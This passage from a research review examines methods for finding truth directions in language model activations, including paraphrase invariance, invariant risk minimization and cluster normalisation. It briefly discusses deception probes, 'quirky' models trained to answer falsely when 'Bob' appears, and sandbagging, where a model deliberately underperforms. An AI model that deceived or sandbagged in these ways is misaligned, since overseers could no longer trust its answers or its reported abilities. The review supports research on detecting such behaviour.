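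Two changes could make the objective favour truth over common belief. One is to find paraphrases that disturb common belief more than truth, perhaps by making a popular misconception harder to recognise. If common belief varied by 0.3 between paraphrases instead of 0.1, the objective would favour truth once β exceeded 1. The other is to use the supervision term, but then the choice of labelled statements matters. If each feature scores 1 for yes and −1 for no, and the labelled statements are "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Portugal", the average scores of true and false statements differ by 2 for both features, so the term doesn't favour either. Adding the misconception that we use only 10% of our brains and the surprising truth that bananas are berries leaves the difference at 2 for truth but reduces it to 0 for common belief.

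*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured these variances in Qwen2-7B, using correct and incorrect answers to the 817 TruthfulQA questions. Within a set of directions chosen to separate correct from incorrect answers, the variance between the two kinds of answer was about 17 times the variance between paraphrases of the same answer. The invented variances in the example give a ratio of 10 for truth. However, the paper's paraphrases only added an opening such as "Simply put" or "In other words" and left the answer unchanged.

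Larger changes in wording can reduce performance far more. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an "honesty direction" using TruthfulQA questions in their original wording. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on that wording, but fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models tested when held-out questions were reworded using synonyms, a different sentence structure, or translation into another language and back. The invariance term should reject such a direction, but it can do so only if the paraphrases differ enough to expose the problem.

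### The Quirky Models benchmark

To find out whether a probe tracks truth or merely the model's output, researchers need a model that gives false answers to questions it could answer correctly. Mallen and colleagues made 96 such "quirky" models by writing 12 datasets of yes-or-no questions and fine-tuning eight language models (training them further on a specific task) separately on each dataset. A quirky model answers correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and makes a systematic error when "Bob" appears.

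Bob's errors follow rules meant to resemble plausible mistakes. On addition problems, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 66 instead of 56 for 25 + 31. On science questions, Bob accepts any answer that appears in the accompanying passage. Bob says a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's most populous city.

The most demanding test fits a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then applies it to the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but need help with hard ones, on which the model may be untruthful. With Alice, "correct" and "what the model will answer" have identical labels (aliasing), so a probe could have learned either. Only its results on the questions with Bob show which it learned.

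Most probes still tracked the correct answer. The best, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. For comparison, a probe that Mallen and colleagues fitted to Bob's own answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and one they fitted to the correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. By their calculation, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between these two scores, while CCS and the top principal component each recovered 54%.

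Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where probes perform close to their best on the kind of data they were fitted on.

CCS and the top principal component need no labels, so they can be fitted on all the questions, including the hard ones and Bob's prompts. But the extra data reduced the recovered share to 15% for CCS and 36% for the top component. Still, these probes were more predictable than those fitted with labels. When one worked well on Alice's easy questions, it usually worked on Bob's hard ones too.

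A further experiment, on Mistral 7B, shows why a paraphrase term seemed worth trying. Mallen and colleagues compared a single template with a mixture of ten or more, assigning one at random to each question. They also tried varied templates that all ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" The table gives the share of the gap recovered in the test from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones:

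| Method | Single template | Mixed templates | Varied templates, same ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| CCS | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| Top principal component | 59% | 6% | 64% |

Mixing the templates hardly affected the probe fitted with labels but made CCS and the top component useless. The information was still in the activations, but differences in wording apparently obscured it. Each question appeared in only one template, so without labels the data contained no evidence that the template was irrelevant. Putting the same question in several templates would provide that evidence, which the invariance term could then use.

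### What the paraphrase term added

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the same benchmark, again going from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, and tried many combinations of the four weights. With the varied templates that share an ending, and averaging over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648. The direction from the average false activation to the average true one, which corresponds to using the supervision term alone, reached 0.63. Equal weights on variance and negation consistency, as in the top-principal-component method, gave 0.611. (These figures are not comparable with the 0.79 above, because they include layers that carry little information about the answer.)

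The small improvement from 0.611 to 0.648 may come from dropping negation consistency rather than from paraphrase invariance. All the settings that included the variance term and left out negation consistency did about equally well, and negation consistency hurt performance when averaged over all layers. At the earliest informative layer, nearly every combination that included the variance term worked well. EleutherAI concluded that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful" and called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

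The importance of variance surprised the team, who had suspected it wouldn't be useful because it has no principled connection with truth. This result fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that CCS also depends more on its confidence term than on its consistency term.

The benchmark may understate what VINC-S and other methods based on contrast pairs can do. Fine-tuning taught the models to give their truthful and untruthful answers at the end of the question, but contrast pairs require activations from one token later, after an answer has been added, and fine-tuning did not cover that position. Mallen and colleagues still got good results there using labels, so the information is present.

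### The weak-to-strong result

EleutherAI cites another negative result, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper whose first author, Collin Burns, had also led the work on CCS. In its experiments, a small model learns a task and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A larger model, the student, trains on those labels. Ideally, the student draws on its own knowledge and does better than the small model instead of copying its mistakes.

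The paraphrase result takes up two sentences in an appendix. The researchers had the student rephrase each input, and added a loss that penalised different predictions for the original and the rephrased version. They found no improvement on a selection of language datasets. They give no figures for this experiment and warn that they did not tune the methods optimally.

This is weak evidence about probing. Fine-tuning changes the student, so the student can satisfy the extra loss by repeating the supervisor's mistakes consistently in both wordings. VINC-S leaves the model unchanged and only chooses among directions that already exist. Results can also differ between the two settings. According to the same appendix, losses that reward confident predictions helped in early experiments with linear probes, but in fine-tuning they usually did less well than the confidence loss that the paper adopted.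 The paper still recommends that future work use consistency between prompts.

A later study by EleutherAI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B. It tried several alternatives to the standard loss, and none was convincingly better. It did not test agreement between paraphrases, so it does not settle whether training for that agreement helps.

EleutherAI thinks paraphrase invariance is worth trying again on more capable models. The method assumes that a model gives similar credence to statements with similar meanings, which is more likely with a stronger model. The largest model in the benchmark has only 12 billion parameters. If a stronger model represented truth more consistently across paraphrases, the invariance term would penalise that representation less and could have a larger weight. But a stronger model might also represent common belief, the closest alternative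 to truth, more consistently, and then the term would be no better at distinguishing the two.

### Removing distractors by normalising groups

Cluster normalisation, Laurito and colleagues' proposed remedy for the "Banana" and "Shed" problem, needs only one wording of each statement. Its clusters are groups of different statements that share a conspicuous feature, such as all the reviews that end in "Banana", rather than sets of paraphrases. The algorithm groups the pairs by their average activations and does not require the feature or the number of groups to be specified in advance.

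Normalising each group separately removes the feature that CCS detected instead of truth, the combination of label and appended word. Within the "Banana" group, every "positive" text has the same score on this feature, say 1, so subtracting the group's average reduces all of them to 0. The same happens to the other three combinations. Differences in truth remain, because "positive" is the right answer for some "Banana" reviews and the wrong one for others.

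Laurito and colleagues also repeated Farquhar and colleagues' test with Alice, the fictional expert on film reviews. On Mistral-7B, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.56 to 0.77, but raised the top component's accuracy only from 0.68 to 0.69. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.85.

VINC-S could handle these distractors only if they varied within a cluster of paraphrases, so a researcher would have to suspect the random word or the opinion and vary it. Cluster normalisation doesn't require this, but it might miss a feature such as sentence length, which varies gradually and may not split the data into groups.

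Neither method removes common belief. In most contrast pairs, people believe one answer and not the other, so averaging the two activations cancels common belief just as it cancels truth. The grouping algorithm therefore can't detect it, and normalisation leaves it in place.

Cluster normalisation also does not make a probe insensitive to instructions. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims that included many common misconceptions, using either a plain prompt or one that introduced a careful "Professor Smith". The top component's accuracy was 0.66 with the plain prompt and 0.79 with the professor, with or without cluster normalisation. A third prompt that left out the professor but kept the instruction to take claims literally and avoid common myths also gave 0.79. Logistic regression trained on labels scored 0.81 with all three prompts, so the activations still contained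 the information about truth under the plain prompt, but it was harder to find without labels.

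## What invariance can identify, with labels and without

In the worked example for VINC-S, the search did not prefer truth to common belief, however heavily it weighted agreement between paraphrases. This could be a weakness of that objective or a limit on any search for stability. Machine learning researchers have studied the question mathematically, both for labelled data collected under several conditions and for unlabelled data in which each item appears in several versions. They found that labels make a large difference.

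### Stable and unstable regression coefficients

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, is a method for finding the causes of a quantity Y by comparing data from several environments. If the mechanism that produces Y from its direct causes stays the same while the environments differ in other ways, a formula that predicts Y from those causes should work equally well everywhere, but a formula that uses the effects of Y may not. The method tests different sets of variables to find those that predict Y with the same distribution of errors in every environment.

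Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with one cause and one effect:

- X₁ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ²
- Y is X₁ plus independent noise, also with variance σ²
- X₂ is Y plus independent noise with variance 1

The environments differ only in σ². If we predict Y from X₁ by least squares, the coefficient is 1 in every environment, because Y is simply X₁ with noise added. If we use X₂ instead, the coefficient is the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂. That is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), or σ²/(σ² + ½), which depends on the environment:

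| σ² | Coefficient of X₁ alone | Coefficient of X₂ alone | Coefficients of X₁ and X₂ together | Squared error with X₁ alone | Squared error with X₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 10.00 | 0.95 |

X₂, an effect of Y, predicts Y better than its cause X₁ does in both environments, so a regression that uses both variables relies heavily on X₂, especially when σ² is large. This works until something else starts to influence X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine an environment that fixes X₂ at one million, where the regression's predictions would be absurd. A prediction from X₁ alone would be unaffected.

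Invariant causal prediction fails on this example because it requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and the variance of the errors made with X₁, σ², changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require only that the best way to predict Y from the chosen features be the same in every environment, even if the size of the errors varies.

### The IRM objective

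Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), splits a predictor into two parts. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for the predictor's average loss in environment e. IRM chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the classifier that minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in each environment e.

Without the constraint, this would be ordinary training on the pooled data. With it, fitting a classifier to the same features in any single environment could produce the same w. This is predictor invariance applied to probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers. The objective must still include the loss, because a predictor that uses no features and makes the same guess everywhere is also invariant.

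For the loss used in logistic regression, and with no restriction on w, the constraint means that the share of inputs with a positive label, among those with a given feature value, must be the same in every environment.

An exact solution is hard to find because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1. It multiplies the predictor's output by a number, set to 1, and measures how fast the loss in each environment would change if that number changed. If the predictor is already the best one for an environment, rescaling its output slightly does not reduce the loss, so the rate of change is zero. IRMv1 squares these rates, multiplies them by a weight the researcher chooses, and adds them to the loss.

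### Truth probing as an IRM problem

To apply IRM to truth probing, one would use activations as the inputs and the labels "true" and "false" as the target. The environments could be templates, topics, speakers or languages. A spurious feature would be one whose relation to truth differs between environments.

Suppose a researcher has two collections of statements made by various speakers. In the first collection, 90% of the statements that their speaker endorses are true, and in the second, 80% are. A probe that reads the speaker's endorsement would do well on the pooled data, so ordinary training might find it. IRM would reject it, because the best probability to assign to an endorsed statement is 0.9 in one collection and 0.8 in the other. This difference in rates is enough, so the data don't need to include a contrarian who reverses every answer. But if the rate were 90% in both collections,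 IRM would provide no grounds for rejecting the probe.

With labels, IRM can also reject common belief, which paraphrasing could not do. Widely believed statements are usually true in a general-knowledge quiz but usually false in a list of popular misconceptions, so common belief violates the constraint. But to set this up, someone must already know which popular beliefs are misconceptions.

Labels cannot distinguish truth from a distractor if the two have identical labels in every environment. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes such aliasing in probes that are fitted in contexts where the model is expected to answer truthfully and then applied where it deceives. In the fitting data, the true answer is always the answer that the task prescribes, so the probe may have learned either. Dividing these data into environments would not show which, because both features predict the labels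 perfectly in each one.

The causal interpretation of IRM fits truth probing less well, because an activation doesn't cause Paris to be in France. But the stability test doesn't depend on that interpretation. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM with a model in which the label comes first and the features depend on it. This is closer to how researchers often build truth datasets, by deciding that a statement should be false and then writing it.

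### How many environments IRM needs

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, every item has some features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere and others, called environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. They assume unlimited data, so any failure is due to the objective and not to a small sample.

In the linear case, the input is a linear mixture of all the features, and Φ must also be linear. Under mild conditions, IRM provably finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environmental dimensions. With as many environments as dimensions, or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss normally relies on environmental features.

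This happens because unstable features can add up to a feature that looks stable. Suppose there are two distractors, the speaker's endorsement and the length of the sentence, each with independent noise of variance 1. The table gives the average score of true statements in three environments. False statements have the same averages with the opposite sign.

| Environment | Endorsement | Length | Sum |
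|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | −2 | 1 | −1 |

When a researcher trains on A and B, the relation between endorsement and truth changes across the two environments, as does the relation between length and truth. But the sum of endorsement and length has exactly the same relation to truth in both and satisfies the IRM constraint. The sum may even appear to classify statements better than the truth feature does. If true statements average 2 on the truth feature, with the same amount of noise, that feature misclassifies 2.3% of statements and the sum only 0.2%. In environment C, however, the sum would classify only 24% correctly. Training on C as well would have prevented this failure, because no combination of the two distractors has the same relation to truth in all three environments.

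Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor.

Nobody knows how many environmental dimensions a language model's activations have, but the number could easily exceed the handful of languages or templates in a typical experiment. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones, repeatedly removing the directions they found and searching again. They found 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models. They did not measure how many of these depend on the setting. If half of them did, the theorem would require 11 environments for the smaller model and about 50 for the larger ones.

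When Φ can be nonlinear, counting dimensions no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs resembling those in the training environments, and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on all other inputs. Almost every training input resembles the others, so the IRM penalty is close to zero. But in a sufficiently different environment, almost no input does, so the predictor relies on the environmental features. If their relation to the label is reversed there, the predictor can be wrong on nearly every input.

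A nonlinear truth probe could similarly track truth in English and Spanish but something else in Basque. Ruling this out would require training environments that nearly cover the possible ones, and ordinary training would probably work too in that case. This is a reason to prefer linear probes when relying on invariance, although even they need many environments.

These theorems concern the solutions that the objective allows or prefers, so a particular training run might do better. In practice, IRM seems to have seldom done so. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's originators, acknowledges that there was only limited evidence that it worked better than ordinary training.

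### Searching for stability without labels

IRM uses labels to measure the loss and to check the constraint. Without labels, a researcher cannot tell whether statements with the same score are equally likely to be true in two environments.

Lopez-Paz nevertheless proposes judging truth by invariance across contexts, without labels. Suppose a training corpus repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" so often that a model assigns it a high probability. A person who heard this from one source would reject it, because encyclopedias, newspapers and teachers all contradict it. Lopez-Paz suggests that different personas, disciplines, framings and languages could take the place of those sources for a language model. The model would list perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answer from each one, and then extract what the answers have in common. If they had nothing in common, it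 should decline to answer.

This is a sketch of a procedure for a model's output, with no experiments. Lopez-Paz also concedes that contexts within one model are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal errors caused by framing, but not errors that run through the whole training corpus, which probably include many popular misconceptions.

Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning*, propose a version of IRM that needs no labels. They require a feature's scores to have the same distribution in every environment. Their linear method, principal invariant component analysis (PICA), works as follows for two environments:

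1. Subtract each environment's average from its data, and compute the covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂.
2. Find all directions u for which (Σ₁ − Σ₂)u = 0.
3. Among these, choose the direction with the largest variance.

The second step can leave many directions, and the third selects the most prominent. So PICA, like VINC-S, will select common belief over truth if both are stable and common belief varies more.

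Requiring equal distributions can also reject truth itself. If true statements score 1 and false ones −1, the variance of the scores is 1 in a quiz where half the statements are true, but 0.64 in a list of misconceptions where only 20% are. Arjovsky and colleagues raise this objection with an example in which the cause X₁ has a different variance in each environment.

The requirement can also be too lenient because, as Veitch and colleagues noted, sets of scores can match as a whole even when individual propositions have swapped scores. Both problems disappear if the same propositions occur in every environment and the researcher compares each proposition's scores across environments.

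### Recovering a block of features

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what such one-by-one comparisons can identify. They studied a common way of training image networks, in which each image appears in two versions, or views, that differ in cropping or colour. The network g learns to give both views similar outputs. To prevent it from giving every image the same output, the loss also rewards variety:

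E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two views, E is the average over images, and H is the entropy, which is largest when the outputs spread evenly over the available range.

They assume that hidden variables of two kinds generate each image. The content variables have the same values in both views, while the style variables may change. They prove that, with unlimited data, a network that minimises the loss has the output

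g(x) = h(c),

where c is the list of all content variables and h is some invertible function. The output therefore contains everything about the content and nothing more. An output that also depended on style would differ between the views, and one that lost some of the content could not spread out as evenly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this result block-identification.

The theorem requires that the hidden variables be continuous, that the process turning them into images be smooth and reversible, and that every style variable have some chance of changing between views. The output must also have as many dimensions as there are content variables, a number a researcher would rarely know in advance.

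Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem doesn't identify any single variable within the block, because h can be any invertible function. Suppose the content consists of truth and common belief. The table shows two ways of describing the four propositions from the earlier example, using 1 for yes and −1 for no:

| Proposition | Truth | Common belief | Truth plus belief | Truth minus belief |
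|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Madrid is in Portugal | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Humans use only 10% of their brains | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Bananas are berries | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns contain the same information as the first two, and all four stay fixed when the wording changes. A network could return either pair of columns, or some other mixture. Without labels, a researcher would not know which of its outputs, if any, was truth.

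Restricting the network to one output, like a truth probe, does not solve the problem, because the loss is then lowest for any stable feature whose scores spread evenly over the range. Stretching or squeezing the scores of any continuous feature can make them spread evenly, so truth, common belief and mixtures of the two can all reach the same minimum.

The experiments by von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest a more constructive use for invariance. They generated images of seven kinds of object, with varying colours, positions and lighting. When the two views were simply different small crops of the same image, the network's output predicted the background colour perfectly but the kind of object no better than chance. When the views also differed in colour, the output predicted the kind of object perfectly and contained almost no information about the background colour. The crops had evidently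 preserved enough information to recognise the object, but the network had used the background instead.

A researcher who suspects a particular distractor can remove it by adding an environment in which it changes. Another feature may then emerge.

### Counting the labelings that remain

CCS faces the same problem, as Farquhar and colleagues proved. Their Theorem 1 concerns any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be the correct answer, the speaker's opinion or the result of a coin toss. Define a probe by

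p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are its probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The consistency term is (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², which becomes (h(q) − h(q))² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is h(q), so the probe answers every question according to h and has the lowest possible loss.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem for real probes, whose probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1. Given any probe and any desired set of answers, one can build a new probe by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the original answer differs from the desired one. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Both pairs miss a sum of one by 0.1, so the consistency term is unchanged. The confidence term is also unchanged if the loss is corrected to treat probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.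 The new probe then gives all the desired answers with the same loss as the original.

Farquhar and colleagues do not consider paraphrases in these theorems, but one can extend their first proof to include them. The extension uses n propositions with k paraphrases each and makes a contrast pair from every paraphrase. It also adds a penalty to the CCS loss for any difference between the probabilities that a probe gives to paraphrases of the same text.

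Without the penalty, CCS treats the nk pairs as separate questions. By Theorem 1, each of the 2ⁿᵏ ways of answering them yes or no can reach zero loss. With the penalty, the loss is zero only if every proposition gets the same answer in all its paraphrases. This leaves one free choice per proposition, or 2ⁿ labelings. Each can still reach zero loss, because h can depend on the proposition alone.

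Requiring answers to stay the same across environments still allows every possible combination of answers to the propositions. In the example with four propositions and four environments, it reduced 2¹⁶ patterns to 2⁴. The number of combinations doesn't depend on k, the number of environments, so adding a hundred paraphrases, or other speakers or languages, would not reduce it if this is the only requirement.

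Requiring answers to respect the logical relations between propositions would rule out some labelings. For instance, we could require the answer to "A and B" to be yes exactly when the answers to A and B are both yes. The answers to simple statements would then determine the answers to compound ones. But if the simple statements are logically independent, any combination of answers to them is still allowed. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues expect further consistency requirements to fail because a model may also represent other people's beliefs, which can be consistent too.

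Even labels would be of little use with an unrestricted probe. Labelling one proposition halves the number of possible labelings but gives no information about the other propositions. After a researcher has labelled nine of ten propositions, two labelings remain, and they disagree about the tenth. To learn anything about unlabelled propositions, the researcher needs an assumption that connects them to the labelled ones, such as a restriction to linear probes.

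### What a linear probe changes

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems prove only that suitable probes exist. Training might not find them, and they might not be "expressible in the probe's function space". A linear probe has only one weight for each entry of the activation, plus a threshold, so it cannot produce every labeling of a large dataset.

On a small dataset, however, a linear probe can produce nearly all possible labelings. Requiring a particular score for a text gives one linear equation in the probe's weights. If there are no more texts than weights, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, some choice of weights satisfies all the equations. With 100 propositions, ten paraphrases each and two texts per contrast pair, there are 2,000 texts. A probe on activations with 4,000 entries has more than enough weights to give these texts any chosen scores, including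 identical scores for all paraphrases of a proposition. Linearity would therefore leave almost all of the 2¹⁰⁰ labelings available. CCS's normalisation excludes only the two that answer every question the same way.

Many of those solutions would need very large weights to exploit tiny differences between activations. A method that limits the weights or favours directions with high variance will avoid them, but the labeling then depends again on which features are prominent.

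With enough data, requiring a probe to be linear greatly limits the labelings it can produce. Suppose a researcher has tested so many propositions and paraphrases that only two features still have stable readings, truth and common belief. Each proposition is then a point on a plane, with its truth score on one axis and its belief score on the other. A linear probe with its threshold at zero divides the plane with a line through the origin. As this line turns through a full circle, it crosses each point twice, and the labeling can change only at these crossings. So n propositions allow at most 2n labelings. For 100 propositions that is 200, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for an unrestricted probe. The four propositions in the table above allow exactly four labelings, which are truth, common belief and the reverse of each.

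A few labels are now very informative. The label for "Paris is in France" shows which end of the direction means "true". The label for "humans use more than 10% of their brains" then rules out common belief as the feature being tracked, and the resulting probe also gives the right answer for bananas. Invariance and linearity together can thus reduce the number of labels needed, but not to zero. As with VINC-S's supervision term, the labels have to include cases where the remaining features disagree.

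The example depends on there being only two stable features, but a real model could have dozens. Boxo and colleagues' results show that restricting probes to linear functions does not by itself leave a single candidate. The same seems to be true of CCS, since Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier work in which Fabien Roger constructed several different probes with both low CCS loss and high accuracy. They also compare their theorems to a known result about disentangled representations, in which each output should correspond to one hidden factor. Such representations appear to be impossible to identify without some supervision.

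### Probes fitted by an invariance criterion

VINC-S seems to be the only published truth or deception probe fitted with IRM or another invariance criterion. In the closest other work, *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) fitted directions for grammatical number, toxicity, and harmful requests that a model should refuse. They used labels throughout, and compared IRM with two related methods and with ordinary logistic regression.

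In the grammar task, the environment was the type of sentence. During training, 95% of singular subjects appeared in simple constructions and 95% of plural ones in constructions with a relative clause. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the clause. The researchers then tested the probes with the same association, with no association and with the association reversed. The task with harmful requests had the same design, with direct requests in one environment and requests disguised by role-play or similar tricks in the other. The table gives the accuracy for one model in each task:

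| Task and model | Association in the test data | Logistic regression | IRM | CARE, shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number, GPT-2 | same as in training | 93.2% | 92.5% | 99.4% |
| | none | 56.6% | 57.0% | 90.9% |
| | reversed | 19.2% | 20.6% | 84.5% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma-2B | same as in training | 94.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| | none | 70.8% | 71.4% | 86.8% |
| | reversed | 46.5% | 47.5% | 81.5% |

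IRM did hardly better than logistic regression. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem may explain this, since these tasks had only two environments and the activations probably contain more than one environmental dimension. Karlekar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a model may encode the same concept somewhat differently in each environment. In that case, no single direction captures the whole concept, and forcing one to be invariant discards useful information.

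Their own method, CARE, fits one direction shared by all environments and, at right angles to it, an additional direction for each environment. The additional directions can absorb whatever is peculiar to their environments, so the shared direction can be used alone when the environment is new or unknown. CARE can include an invariance penalty, but the version that performed so well on harmful requests had none. Across ten combinations of task, model and layer, a version without any penalty was chosen on validation data three times, and the IRM penalty was never chosen. Separating what is shared from what is specific may therefore matter more than penalising instability, at least for these concepts.

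A simpler approach is to pool labelled data from many domains. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a linear probe trained on all of its domains performed well on each, although some probes trained on a single domain failed on others. Ordinary training can therefore find a direction that works across those domains. The result does not show whether an invariance penalty would help on a domain absent from the training data.

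Ordinary training on one domain may also miss information that transfers to others. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.71 on reports about insider trading. When they used labelled insider-trading examples to choose about 15 of the first 100 principal components, but still trained the probe only on role-playing data, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The same procedure raised it from 0.61 to 0.83 for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

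Yoo and Skapars also tried to choose components without any data from the new domain. They had a language model describe what each component seemed to represent and rate how well it would generalise. Probes using the highest-rated components reached 0.88 on insider trading but only 0.66 on sandbagging. Another way to choose components would be by their stability across several training domains, but Yoo and Skapars could not test this because they trained on only one.

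## Does the truth direction survive a change of wording or instructions?

A search for stable features can find truth only if the model represents truth in a stable way, as premise 2 of the invariance argument assumes. The mildest test changes only the wording or the surrounding text and keeps the claim, the speaker and the language fixed. Some researchers apply the original probe unchanged to the new text, which shows whether the old direction still works. Others fit a new probe to the new text, which shows whether the activations still contain the information in an accessible form. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends reporting both results before concluding that a representation has changed.

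### The Professor Smith prompts

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA the three prompts that Laurito and colleagues later reused. One was a default prompt. The "literal" prompt told the model to avoid common myths and to decline to comment unless completely certain, and the "professor" prompt presented the same instructions as if they had been given to a Professor Smith. These instructions came from the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, which had found that they improved models' answers, so nobody had designed them to mislead a probe.

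On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods were less accurate with the default prompt than with the other two, especially the top principal component and k-means. The literal prompt improved accuracy without mentioning the professor, so the character was not essential. On two smaller T5 models the differences were less systematic, and on one of them most methods were close to chance with every prompt. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such instructions. They add that there is no principled way to choose the prompt that best elicits what a model knows.

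The experiment shows that the feature an unsupervised search finds can change with the prompt. It does not measure any of the three kinds of invariance, because they fitted new classifiers under each prompt. Laurito and colleagues' labelled probe did equally well under all three prompts, so on Mistral-7B the instructions probably just made truth more prominent. Some of the effect may also be legitimate, because an instruction to read a question literally can change the claim being evaluated, for example when the question is about a proverb.

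### Nine tasks, with and without a question

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used labelled probes to measure the effect of instructions on the direction itself. They fitted a probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on nine kinds of statement:

| Task | Example of a true statement |
|---|---|
| Single fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
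| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| Counting over six cities | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. |
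| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Poulis and colleagues gave the model each statement either on its own or between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:", and trained a probe on the last-token activations in each condition. They measured direction invariance by the cosine similarity of the two probes' directions and by the AUROC of a probe trained in one condition and applied to the other without retraining, neither of which tests predictor invariance.

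In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions had low cosine similarity on every task through the early and middle layers. They were almost at right angles for single, negated and paired facts, and they became more similar in the last layers for arithmetic and counting.

Two directions at right angles can both track truth. For example, if every true statement has the activation (2, 2) and every false one (−2, −2), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each separate the statements perfectly. The transfer results are therefore more informative than the angles about whether a probe would keep working. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes fitted on bare statements to the versions with the question, performance on single and negated facts dropped sharply at some layers but not at others. Performance on the counting tasks dropped substantially throughout. Arithmetic performance dropped less, and its largest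 drop was at layer 12, where the one-operation probe had an AUROC of only about 0.65 even on bare statements.

Whether there was an instruction mattered much more than how it was worded. Poulis and colleagues also asked the model whether a statement was "TRUE or FALSE", and whether it was able to evaluate the statement's truthfulness or, for arithmetic, its correctness. Probes fitted under these different instructions had very similar directions.

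This contrasts with Noël's finding that directions for recognising a test depend strongly on wording, with only about 27% of the direction common to all wordings. The difference may come from how the directions are computed. Noël subtracts activations under one wording from activations under another, so the directions partly measure the wording. In a truth probe, the same instruction precedes true and false statements, so whatever it adds to both cancels out.

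Instructions also helped some probes generalize. At layer 25 of the same Llama model, a probe fitted on one-operation arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three tasks that require only recalling facts, which rose to 1.0 with an instruction. A probe fitted on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to those tasks without an instruction, but reached 0.96 with one. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly in probes fitted on counting.

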